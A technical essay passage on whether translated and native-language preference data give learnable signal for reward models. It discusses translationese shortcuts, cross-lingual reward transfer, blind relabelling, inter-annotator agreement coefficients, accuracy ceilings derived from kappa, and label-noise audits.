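Translation can also create a signal that has little to do with the content of the answers. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) built preference data to tune Aya 23, an open model for 23 languages. They translated about 50,000 English prompts and obtained two answers to each. Command, which works mainly in English, wrote one, which they then translated. Command R+, which had multilingual training, wrote the other directly in the target language. A reward model ranked the two, and the translated answer lost 91% of the time.

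This was partly intentional. Dang and colleagues wanted to steer Aya away from translationese, the unnatural style of translated text, and they acknowledge that the label mostly reflects whether an answer is a translation. Even so, with the number of prompts fixed, training on all 23 languages instead of English alone raised the DPO-tuned model's win rate against the original Aya from 43.3% to 47.0%. GPT-4 Turbo judged the comparisons and could declare ties. The best model won 54.4% of comparisons. It was trained with an online method, in which the reward model scores new answers that the policy generates in each language, so training did not depend on the translated answers.

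However, the same pairs would be misleading as a test of learnable signal, because a rule that always picks the untranslated answer scores 91% on them. A reward model that had learned only this rule would score well on held-out pairs but be useless for comparing two answers that a policy had written directly in the language. The shortcut can also inflate agreement between AI judges. Two judges that each independently picked the untranslated answer 91% of the time would agree on 84% of pairs.

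The shortcut of spotting translationese works only when exactly one answer in a pair is a translation. It gives no advantage in a fully translated dataset such as the one in *RELIC*.

If a dataset records where each answer came from, a team can first measure how often the rule "pick the untranslated answer" matches the labels. It can then measure a model's accuracy separately on the pairs in which the translated answer won. A model that uses only this rule gets all of these pairs wrong and all the others right, so its accuracies on the two groups average exactly 50%.

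Without such records, the team can make its own translated text. Zhang and colleagues did this in 30 languages, with 200 items in each. They took a text by a human writer, produced a second version by back-translation (translating into another language and back again), and asked an AI judge to choose between the two in both orders. Their measure of bias is

$$S_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks the translated version in both orders}}{\text{pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders}}$$

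GPT-4o picked the translated version more often in low-resource languages than in others. A judge with ordinary fine-tuning had a bias of 0.247, so it still preferred the human text in about three quarters of its consistent verdicts. Zhang and colleagues' training method reduced the bias to 0.083.

They treat zero as ideal, but for a reward model trained on pairs like Dang's, zero could be a bad sign, because a model that only detects translations would always pick the human version. A better test for this shortcut varies translation and quality separately. The team starts with pairs in which native speakers agree on the better answer. It back-translates only the better answer, then only the worse one, and keeps the versions whose meaning and length have hardly changed. If accuracy is high when only the worse answer is back-translated and far below 50% when only the better one is, the model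 is scoring translation rather than content.

The bias may not go in the direction a team expects. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), most language models assigned higher probability to machine-translated Swedish sentences than to human alternatives, even where the awkward wording was obvious. An AI judge with the same bias could score below chance on Dang's pairs even if it were competent in the language.

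### English labels compared with translated ones

If translation weakens labels, a reward model trained on the English originals might do better in Korean than one trained on Korean translations. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested this with 86,000 English pairs and machine translations of them into four languages. They trained two multilingual 3-billion-parameter models separately on each version and evaluated them on a translated RewardBench. Each cell below shows average accuracy after training on the translated pairs, then after training on the English ones.

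| Test language | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% → 79.3% | 75.5% → 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% → 79.0% | 75.8% → 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% → 71.6% | 68.5% → 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% → 70.2% | 69.4% → 72.2% |

English training won in all eight comparisons. Every label in the experiment was English in origin, so the result doesn't show that English labels are better than labels from Korean speakers, or prove that translation damaged the labels. Hong and colleagues favour the explanation that training in other languages disturbs the model more. They fed each trained model the same text in five languages and measured how alike its internal representations were. English training left these representations closest to the original model's, while Korean training made them most alike across languages. Training on native Korean pairs, and then on an English translation of them,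 would help to separate the two explanations.

The Chinese results show that one failed training run can be misleading. After training on translated pairs, the Llama model scored 52.6% on Chinese reasoning, which looks close to no signal, but it scored 79.3% on the same test after training on the English originals. English training is not always the safer choice, though. On Chinese chat, training on the translated pairs gave higher scores than training on the originals, by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.1 for Qwen.

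In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined translation in the other direction, from the target language into English. They scored answers in four other languages with the implicit reward of a Llama model trained with DPO on English data. The table shows how often each scoring method agreed with GPT-4o on 100 pairs per language.

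| What the model scored | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer, English prompt | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Original answer, original prompt | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Answer translated into English, English prompt | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |

For comparison, a separate reward model trained on human preferences from many languages scored 61 to 63%.

The translate-to-English scores are no different from chance. Even with all 400 pairs combined, 46.75% is only 1.3 standard deviations below 50%. Yet the same model found a signal in the answers when it scored the untranslated text against an English prompt. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the answers. When they trained a policy on the translate-to-English scores, its performance fell in every language except English.

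The experiment may exaggerate the loss for two reasons. The pairs came from those the English-prompt method had selected, which could favour that method. The scores were also implicit, and Razin and colleagues found that implicit scores carry over to translated answers less well than those of an explicit reward model.

Results from Basque suggest that the effect of translated labels depends on the model trained on them. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) translated UltraFeedback, a large English dataset with preference labels from GPT-4, to get 61,135 Basque pairs, which they used for DPO on two 8-billion-parameter models. One was a standard Llama 3.1, and the other had been further trained on about 520 million words of Basque and on translated instructions. A native speaker graded the answers to 100 prompts.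 After DPO, correct answers rose from 23 to 30 for the Basque-adapted model and fell from 6 to 2 for the standard one.

With 100 prompts, a rise of seven has a standard error of about six, so both changes could be due to chance. If they are real, the same labels improved a model that could read Basque and worsened one that largely couldn't. The standard model answered 91 of the prompts correctly in English, so its low score in Basque came from its poor Basque.

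*CroCo* gives the most recent argument that preference comparisons remain valid after translation. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 9-billion-parameter model did worse with translated data than with English data in five of six languages. With DPO, training in the target language did better than English-only training in four of the six. The paper's explanation is that noise affecting both answers leaves their ranking intact. But in the DPO experiment only the prompts were translated, and the model wrote its own answers in each language. The result therefore supports translating prompts and collecting new answers, but it doesn't show whether labels still fit when the answers are translated too.

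### Native data and native tests

Recent evidence on native versus translated data is mostly indirect. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares language models trained on native Norwegian text with models trained on translated text, before any preference tuning. It warns that a model trained on translations shares the frame of a translated benchmark, so the benchmark partly tests how well the model absorbed that frame. The warning applies to Hong's experiment and to M-RewardBench, whose test pairs are translations. A team should therefore keep some native pairs for testing, even if it can't afford enough of them for training.

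Small native test sets are feasible. *MENLO* (2025) contains 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties. Human annotators showed high agreement on these pairs, and AI judges without special training did worse than people. For *Pak3H* (2026), native annotators adapted the material for Urdu by hand, because automatic translation tends to carry over English biases and unsuitable cultural content.

Native labels don't solve the problem if the answers come from English-centred models. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that Polish models tuned on more than 40,000 manually annotated items picked up habits from English in their Polish. It attributes this to preferred answers that came from models trained mostly on English. The annotators could only choose between the answers they were given.

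### The blind relabelling test

To find out whether translation has broken the labels, a team can ask native speakers to label some of the pairs again:

1. Draw at least 200 translated pairs at random, remove the labels and shuffle the order of the answers.
2. Have two or more native speakers judge every pair independently. Let them mark a pair as "no difference" or "makes no sense".
3. On the pairs that the speakers decided, calculate how often they match the original labels and how often they match one another.
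4. Do the same with English speakers and the English originals.

Many "no difference" verdicts suggest that translation has erased the preferences, and many "makes no sense" verdicts suggest damage to the text itself. For the remaining pairs, the team needs to know how many labels still fit. Let S be the rate at which two speakers agree with each other and L the rate at which a speaker agrees with the label. If the speakers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the share q of labels that fit the translated text follows from

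$$2q - 1 = \frac{2L - 1}{\sqrt{2S - 1}}$$

Suppose two speakers agree on 82% of pairs. Each is then right 90% of the time and would match intact labels at the same rate. This is higher than 82% because only the speaker can be wrong in that comparison. If the speakers match the labels only 74% of the time, q is 80%, and one label in five no longer fits. With one speaker's verdicts on 200 pairs, the margin of error on q is nearly eight points either way, before counting the uncertainty in S.

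The formula's estimate is meaningless when the speakers hardly agree with each other, because S is then close to 50%. The estimate is also wrong if the speakers share a bias, such as favoring longer answers, because that raises their agreement without making them more accurate.

The test includes the English control because the labels may have been poor before translation. Wu's annotators, for example, often disagreed with the labels of an untranslated English dataset. A team that tested only a translation of that dataset would probably have blamed the translator.

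If the labels fit the English text much better than the translation, the cause could still be a difference in values between the two groups of speakers. Bilingual annotators can help settle this by judging the English originals of the disputed pairs after they finish the blind labelling, again without seeing the labels. If the same person picks the answer the label prefers in English but the other one in translation, the translation has changed the preference.

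## Swahili and Indonesian annotators: what agreement coefficients show

Blind relabelling gives no usable estimate when native speakers hardly agree with one another, and low agreement can mean several things. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained Fikiria, a model that solves school maths problems in Swahili, and compared its solutions with GPT-4o's on 54 problems. Two native speakers, both co-authors, judged every pair without knowing which model had written which solution, either picking one or calling a tie. Their verdicts matched on 41% of the problems.

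Ties explain most of the mismatch. One rater called a tie on 51% of the problems and the other never did. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| | GPT-4o better | Fikiria better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who used ties | 20 | 6 | 28 |
| Rater who never did | 38 | 16 | 0 |

The first rater expressed a preference on 26 problems, so the raters could match on at most 26. They matched on 22 of those, or 85%.

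Two raters can disagree about how big a difference must be to count and still agree about which solution is better, so the direction of a preference can be clear even when their verdicts rarely match. Both Swahili raters favoured GPT-4o, one by 38 to 16 and the other by 20 to 6. Coin tosses would give GPT-4o a lead at least that large about once in 500 tries for the first rater and once in 200 for the second. Lundin and colleagues put the probability that GPT-4o is really preferred at 0.999. The size of its lead is less certain. They estimate 24.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 40, while the counts above give 33.

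This evidence comes from only two people, one in Kenya and one in Tanzania. If Swahili speakers were evenly divided between those who usually prefer GPT-4o and those who usually prefer Fikiria, two randomly chosen raters would still favour the same model half the time. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how risky it can be to generalise from a few raters. Three raters scored eight systems on 290 items, and the differences between systems were highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶) when the analysis treated these raters as the only ones of interest. The differences were not significant (p = 0.76) when it treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, because they ranked the systems so differently.

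### Four ways to correct for luck

Raw agreement includes matches that happen by luck. Most agreement coefficients remove them in the same way, by comparing the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e expected from luck:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate P_e. In the table, a_k and b_k are the shares of label k in each rater's verdicts, π_k is its share in all verdicts combined, and q is the number of possible labels.

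| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Swahili verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | Σ a_k b_k | 0.16 |
| Fleiss' κ | Σ π_k² | 0.02 |
| Krippendorff's α | Σ π_k², with a small-sample correction | 0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1) | 0.15 |

Cohen's κ works for two raters and lets each have their own habits. Fleiss' κ allows any fixed number of raters per item. For an item with N raters, of whom n_k choose label k, the observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that match:

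$$P_i = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)$$

P_o is then the average over all items. Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so α also works for ratings, where 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. α can handle missing labels too.

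Krippendorff's α and Cohen's κ differ on the Swahili verdicts, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent for two annotators with complete data. Like Fleiss' κ, α pools both raters' labels when estimating chance agreement, so their different use of ties counts as disagreement and brings the coefficient almost to zero. Cohen's κ is somewhat higher because it uses each rater's own label frequencies, which allows for one rater using ties and the other not.

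Cohen's κ also depends on how the labels are defined. On the 26 problems that both raters decided, κ is between 0.43 and 0.65 if the labels are "GPT-4o" and "Fikiria", depending on which way the four mismatches went. This calculation treats the raters' shared preference for GPT-4o as chance agreement. If the labels are instead "first solution" and "second solution", with the order chosen at random, each label comes up about half the time, so the expected agreement is 50% and κ is about 0.69. The second definition is the right one for deciding whether there is anything to learn, because a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style.

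In *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of how language models phrase things in different languages, two annotators of Japanese sentence pairs mostly agreed, but κ for the direction of the preference was exactly 0. The control set they labelled contained only pairs in which the first annotator preferred the native phrasing. Because that annotator's labels never varied, the agreement expected by chance equalled the observed agreement. Shuffling the order of the two sentences in each pair and labelling them by position would have given a high κ for the same judgments.

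When annotators must choose between two responses shown in random order, all four coefficients are about 2P_o − 1, so a team that collects new labels this way can avoid much of the argument about which coefficient to use.

### When one label dominates

Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't reduce chance agreement on ties. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94.6% of safety judgments in its seven-language benchmark were ties. If two raters chose "tie" that often at random and split their other verdicts evenly between the two answers, they would both choose "tie" on 0.946², or 89.5%, of the items. Including the rare matches on an answer, they would agree on about 90%.

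Cohen's κ for these raters averages zero, while Gwet's AC1 is about 0.89. When one label dominates, the AC1 formula gives a low estimate of chance agreement, only 5% here, so nearly all the matches count as real agreement.

κ can also be low when annotators agree on most items, and AC1 was designed for this case. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in 11.8% of cases. The reported coefficients imply raw agreement of about 88%, yet κ was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 84% of items, but Fleiss' κ was 0.25 and AC1 was 0.88. The confidence interval for κ included zero, since a few disagreements on the rare label can change κ a lot.

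A team looking for a learnable signal should prefer κ, even though it seems harsh. A model that always predicts "tie" matches 94.6% of those safety judgments, but its κ is 0. AC1 would be high even if the labels were unrelated to the text. However, κ needs more data when the labels are skewed. In 200 such judgments, each rater would prefer one of the responses only about 11 times, far too few for a stable estimate.

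AC1 and its version for ratings, AC2, are also hard to compare across languages. *Beyond Factual QA* (Bhalerao, Guan et al., 2026) used AC2 because its ratings of mentoring advice were skewed. AC2 was 0.67 in Romanian, 0.37 in Chinese, 0.28 in English and 0.26 in Hindi. Romanian raters may have agreed more about quality, or they may have used fewer points of the scale. Agreement was almost as low in English as in Hindi, so the low Hindi figure may not be due to the language.

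### Agreement on ratings and agreement on pairs

The Indonesian preference data seem to have the opposite problem from the Swahili verdicts, because their agreement looks almost too high. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 prompts in Indonesian and five model answers to each. Two groups of native speakers rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency, and chose the best answer to each prompt. Krippendorff's α between the groups was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. The researchers turned the annotations into 4,099 preference pairs but report no agreement figure for the pairs or for the choice of best answer.

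A rough conversion is possible. Suppose each rating is the answer's real quality plus an independent error, both with bell-shaped distributions, and that raters use the scale in the same way. The coefficient α is then the share of the variation that comes from quality, and two raters prefer the same answer in a random pair with probability

$$P_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \alpha}{\pi}$$

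An α of 0.965 converts to 92% agreement on pairs, or a κ of 0.83, and an α of 0.862 converts to 83%, or a κ of 0.66. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports both kinds of measurement, so we can check the conversion against its results. Its α on grades from 0 to 4 was 0.571, which predicts a κ of 0.39 for choices between two answers. The observed κ was 0.421, with a 95% interval from 0.335 to 0.505.

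The conversion probably overstates the expected agreement for IndoPref. Its α covers answers to all the prompts, and some of the variation in quality is between prompts, since every model may do well on an easy question and badly on a hard one. A preference pair excludes this variation because it compares two answers to the same prompt. If half of the variation were between prompts, the expected agreement for fluency would fall from 83% to 77%.

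How to interpret the α of 0.862 between the groups also depends on whether each group's rating came from one person or was an average, which the study does not report. The study had 17 annotators in total. If each group's rating averaged eight people, that α would be consistent with an α of only 0.44 between individuals.

The rating instructions may have raised α too. For maths prompts, a wrong answer without working scored 1 for relevance, a correct answer without working scored 3, and a correct answer with complete working scored 5. Two annotators who follow these rules will agree closely, but they may still prefer different solutions when both are correct.

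Ratings can also understate how much annotators agree on pairs. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the three raters gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Two raters' scores were weakly correlated (0.166), but their α was −0.109 because α counts one rater's generosity as disagreement. Generosity cancels out in a pair, since it raises both scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, found higher agreement when annotators chose between items than when they rated them. Annotators still had different habits when choosing, with tie rates ranging from 0% to 25.7%.

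Some teams get reliable pairs from unreliable ratings by keeping only pairs whose ratings differ widely. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had two people rate each Korean answer from 1 to 5, then paired answers scoring above 3 with answers scoring 2 or less. The best AI judge chose the higher-rated answer in 89% of the resulting pairs. This is good evidence of a signal in the pairs they kept, but little evidence of one in close comparisons, which are common when a policy generates two answers to the same prompt.

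For Indonesian, the judges' accuracy is better evidence of a learnable signal than α. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 74.3% of the IndoPref labels, far above chance on 4,099 pairs. But its accuracy was only 58.0% on pairs from translation tasks, where eight of the twelve judges scored between 40.6% and 50.4%. The best judge reached 60.9%, which is about four standard deviations above chance if there were 345 translation pairs, as the percentages imply. So the translation pairs carry some signal, but much less than the two α values suggest.

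### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

How much a model can learn from labels on which people disagree depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. For each pair, let p be the share of annotators in a large pool who prefer the first answer, and let d = 2p − 1. Then d is 0 if the pool is evenly split and 1 or −1 if it is unanimous. Two annotators drawn at random choose the same answer with probability

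$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1+d^2}{2}$$

Averaging over all pairs gives the raw agreement rate. If the labels are balanced, the expected agreement is one half, and so

$$\kappa = 2P_o - 1 = \mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

A model that has to match the label of one random annotator does best by choosing the answer that most of the pool prefers. This answer is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), or (1 + |d|)/2. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same principle for any number of labels, so the lowest possible error on an item is one minus the share of the most common label.

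The accuracy ceiling is therefore (1 + E|d|)/2. Since |d| is never above 1, it is never smaller than d², which means that E|d| is at least κ. The average of |d| also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², so E|d| is at most √κ. Together these give

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

The left-hand side is the raw agreement rate.

| κ | Lowest possible ceiling (raw agreement) | Highest possible ceiling |
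|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 72.4% |
| 0.4 | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| 0.67 | 83.5% | 90.9% |
| 0.8 | 90.0% | 94.7% |

A κ of 0.2 is "slight" agreement on a widely used scale, yet it allows a ceiling on model accuracy anywhere from 60% to 72%. The ceiling is 60% if annotators are unanimous on one pair in five and evenly split on the rest. It is 72% if every pair has a 72% majority. In the second case, two annotators agree only 60% of the time because both are unpredictable, while a model that always picks the majority's answer matches an annotator 72% of the time.

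If κ is truly zero, d is zero for every pair. The pool is then evenly split on each pair, so no model can predict the pool's labels better than chance.

Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell where in its possible range the accuracy ceiling lies, because the share of unanimous votes then depends only on κ. Five labels are enough in principle. With a κ of 0.2, four-to-one votes occur on about 25% of pairs if annotators always agree on a fifth of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, and on about 40% if every pair has the same mild majority preference.

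For choices between two answers, at least, the derivation shows that raw agreement is the lowest value the ceiling can have, though researchers often treat it as the ceiling itself. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of 13 languages, proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for a classifier. Its classifiers for Albanian and Spanish were barely better than random but very close to the annotators' agreement, so by that standard they looked as good as they could be.

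*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons, each judged by three experts, who agreed 71.4% of the time (κ = 0.428). The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound and concludes that its own system, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. By the formula, the ceiling is between 71% and 83%, so the system could still have as many as 17 points to gain.

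The same reasoning explains how Wu's reward model could match more of the labels than people did. If Wu's annotators were interchangeable with the original ones, their 56.1% match implies a κ of about 0.12 and a ceiling of up to 67% on a model's match with the labels, which is consistent with the reward model's 61%. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an α of 0.25 among annotators who judged English preference pairs, and a 59% match with the original labels. An α of 0.25 would put the ceiling between 62% and 75%.

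### What breaks the link

The derivation uses the true κ, but a team has only an estimate. With balanced labels and two raters, the standard error is about √((1 − κ²)/n). An estimate of 0.2 from 200 pairs has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.34, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 53% to 79%. Even an estimate of zero from 200 pairs is compatible with a true κ of 0.14 and a ceiling as high as 69%.

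Agreement between two people is a poor way to detect a weak preference that most speakers share. Suppose 55% of speakers prefer the better answer in every pair. A model that always picks that answer matches a speaker's choice 55% of the time, and about 620 pairs are enough to distinguish this from chance. Two speakers agree on only 50.5% of pairs, and distinguishing that from chance would take about 62,000 pairs. Low agreement on a small sample is therefore no reason to skip training a reward model and testing it on held-out pairs.

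Another problem is that estimating the ceiling directly from vote shares overstates it when each pair has few annotators. If three people toss coins, the larger side has 75% of the votes on average, so labels with no signal appear to have a ceiling of 75%. Inoshita tested several corrections on GoEmotions, a collection of English comments with about 3.4 annotators each. Depending on the method, the share of the same classifier's error due to unavoidable disagreement ranged from 38%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, to 103%, which is impossible. A team can reduce the problem by taking the majority from some annotators and scoring it against others. The limits based on κ avoid it because having few annotators doesn't inflate the agreement between pairs of them.

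Shared habits also produce agreement. If two raters each pick the first answer 80% of the time without reading, and both see the answers in the same order, they will agree on 68% of pairs. A team that assumed balanced labels would calculate a κ of 0.36, whereas Cohen's κ would be zero. Shuffling the order separately for each rater is safer and reduces the agreement of such raters to 50%.

Shuffling does not remove agreement that comes from a shared preference for longer answers. Two raters who each pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and otherwise choose at random, agree on 68% of pairs, which gives a κ of 0.36. A reward model could reach 80% accuracy on their labels by counting words. Real preferences for length are usually weaker. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the longer answer in about 60% of comparisons, perhaps partly because it was better. A uniform 60% preference would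 produce a κ of only 0.04. To see how much raters agree when length is not a factor, a team can recalculate κ on pairs of nearly equal length.

Opposite tastes can hide a learnable signal. Suppose half the speakers always prefer formal answers and the other half always prefer informal ones. Two random speakers agree half the time, κ is zero, and a model of the pooled population has nothing to learn. But a model given each speaker's group could predict every label. The team can detect this case by calculating agreement for each pair of annotators, because some pairs will agree almost always and others almost never.

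Repeating some items also helps. In the Twitter study, annotators labeled some posts twice and agreed with themselves more than with each other in all but one dataset. High self-agreement with low agreement between people suggests stable individual tastes, while low self-agreement suggests guessing, carelessness or pairs of nearly equal quality.

The annotator pool also has to be the one whose labels will be used to evaluate the model. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that exceeded the usual agreement between experts who read brain recordings. All the labels came from one team, and a model can match one team's labels more closely than two teams match each other's. A reward model trained and tested on one Swahili rater's choices could also exceed the usual agreement between raters, but that would not show that it can predict what other Swahili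 speakers prefer.

### The argument over cut-offs

Many researchers judge labels by fixed limits on agreement coefficients, which go back to Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis: 0.8 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable and anything lower is suspect. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta (1996) urged dialogue researchers to adopt κ because the various statistics they were using were hard to interpret or compare. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) argued that a single limit can't show whether labels are fit for machine learning.

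They found that a learning algorithm can tolerate low reliability if the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the algorithm can learn it as easily as the real signal, and its test results look better than they should. The two Swahili raters could easily produce such a pattern. If the rater who favoured ties labelled all the maths problems and the other labelled all the conversations, a model could predict ties by recognising maths. Its accuracy on held-out pairs labelled the same way would rise, even though it had learned nothing about quality.

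The limits remain in use. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how models reason about relationships between people, cites an α of 0.8125, just above the limit, as a reason to consider its data reliable for training. But high agreement shows only that annotators are consistent, and James points out that it can come from biased or overly simple instructions. James also reports growing doubts about fixed limits for subjective tasks.

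Agreement in preference data rarely comes close to 0.67. For choices between two answers, it was 0.25 in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 0.42 in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* and 0.43 in the study of research reports. A team that applied the limit strictly would discard all three datasets, although even the lowest value allows a model to be right at least 62% of the time. The limits make more sense for test sets and for research that draws conclusions from individual labels. With a κ of 0.2, a single label is too uncertain for either purpose.

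Averaging several annotators' labels can raise reliability without changing the annotators. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, reliability rose from an α of 0.571 for one person's grade to 0.802 for the average of a small panel, roughly what the standard formula predicts for three people. By the same formula, a team starting from a reliability of 0.2 would need 16 annotators per pair to reach 0.8. For the same money, the team could collect one label each on 16 times as many pairs. Which option is better for training depends on how well a reward model learns from noisy labels.

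## Audits of human labels: error, differing values or no preference

A low κ can come from careless work, different tastes or annotators who have no opinion about the answers. The cause matters because a team can correct careless labels but not a difference in taste, and collecting more labels won't help if the annotators have no preference.

Almost all detailed audits use English data. The main exception is Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It also covers French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, all of which have plenty of potential annotators. The error rates from these audits don't apply to a language like Bodo, because they depend on the prompts, the answers and the people hired. Several of the methods would still work, and the cheapest needs only one annotator per pair.

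### Disagreement as error

People can often settle a disagreement by talking about it, which suggests that at least one of them had missed something. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier project in which researchers compared summaries of online posts. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after discussion, though some may have given way to a colleague.

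Changing suspect labels can also improve training. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF, the English dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and then flipped the 25% of labels that conflicted with the model's scores. A DPO-tuned model scored 51.0 with the original labels and 55.7 after the flips. On a dataset of summaries, where 20% of the labels changed, the score rose only from 59.4 to 60.2.

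These gains don't prove that the flipped labels were mistakes. If 70% of people prefer one answer, 30% of careful annotators will still choose the other, and flipping their labels moves the data towards the majority's taste.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are suspect. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. In outline, Cleanlab takes a classifier's predictions for items the classifier did not see in training. For each label, it averages the probability the classifier gives that label across the items that carry it. It then flags an item if the classifier gives a label other than the item's own a probability at least as high as that other label's average.

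Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items. That total is two items for each of the 160,800 pairs in the training set, so the tool apparently classified each answer separately as "preferred" or "rejected". This produces conflicts even when every label is right, because a mediocre answer beats a bad one and loses to a good one. If annotators always pick the better of two answers drawn at random from the same range of quality, an answer that is better than 60% of the others wins 60% of its comparisons. Even a classifier given the exact quality of every answer could do no better than predict "preferred" for the top half, and its predictions would disagree with about a quarter of the labels.

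The estimates for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, all of which include ratings of individual answers. It flagged 48% in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, is built from comparisons. With a classifier that had learned nothing, Cleanlab would flag about half the items, so the 48% may be due more to a poor classifier than to wrong labels. A classifier that couldn't process Bodo would produce a similar figure however good the labels were.

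*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used a different statistical method to flag 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set, then checked the flags by asking AI models whether the labels were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the labels wrong for 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. Flagging therefore helped find likely errors, but most flags were false alarms by this model's standard.

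AI models also applied that standard differently. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but when two other models checked the same pairs, all three agreed on only 38. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 60 to 68% of pairs. They differed mainly in how strict they were before calling a label wrong, so even the 18.4% is a rough estimate.

### Disagreement as a real difference

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that annotators often disagree because they want different things. The team obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been released with only combined labels. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference.

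The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely reasons into ten groups. A pair could have several reasons, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
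| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors in the answers contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements, while length alone contributed to about 40%. One person asking whether to give a gold or silver necklace may want 356 words of advice and another may want 53, so neither choice is a labelling mistake.

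However, the researchers inferred these reasons from the text and did not ask the annotators. They agreed moderately with each other on the reasons (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). A difference in length also doesn't prove that an annotator has a stable preference for short answers, because the same person might choose the longer one if asked again.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can tell contested pairs from agreed ones. They measured how often a model scored the two answers in a contested pair closer together than the two in an agreed pair, where chance is 0.5. Standard reward models, including two with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority vote didn't help.

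A small score gap is therefore poor evidence that people disagree about a pair. A model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each answer was somewhat better at detecting disagreement, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and just as accurate at predicting preferences. To find out whether people disagree, a team needs several annotators to label at least some of its data.

The same experiment shows that contested data can still carry a learnable signal. The standard models matched individual annotators' choices 64 to 68% of the time, well above chance, even though the test data included the contested pairs.

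### No preference at all

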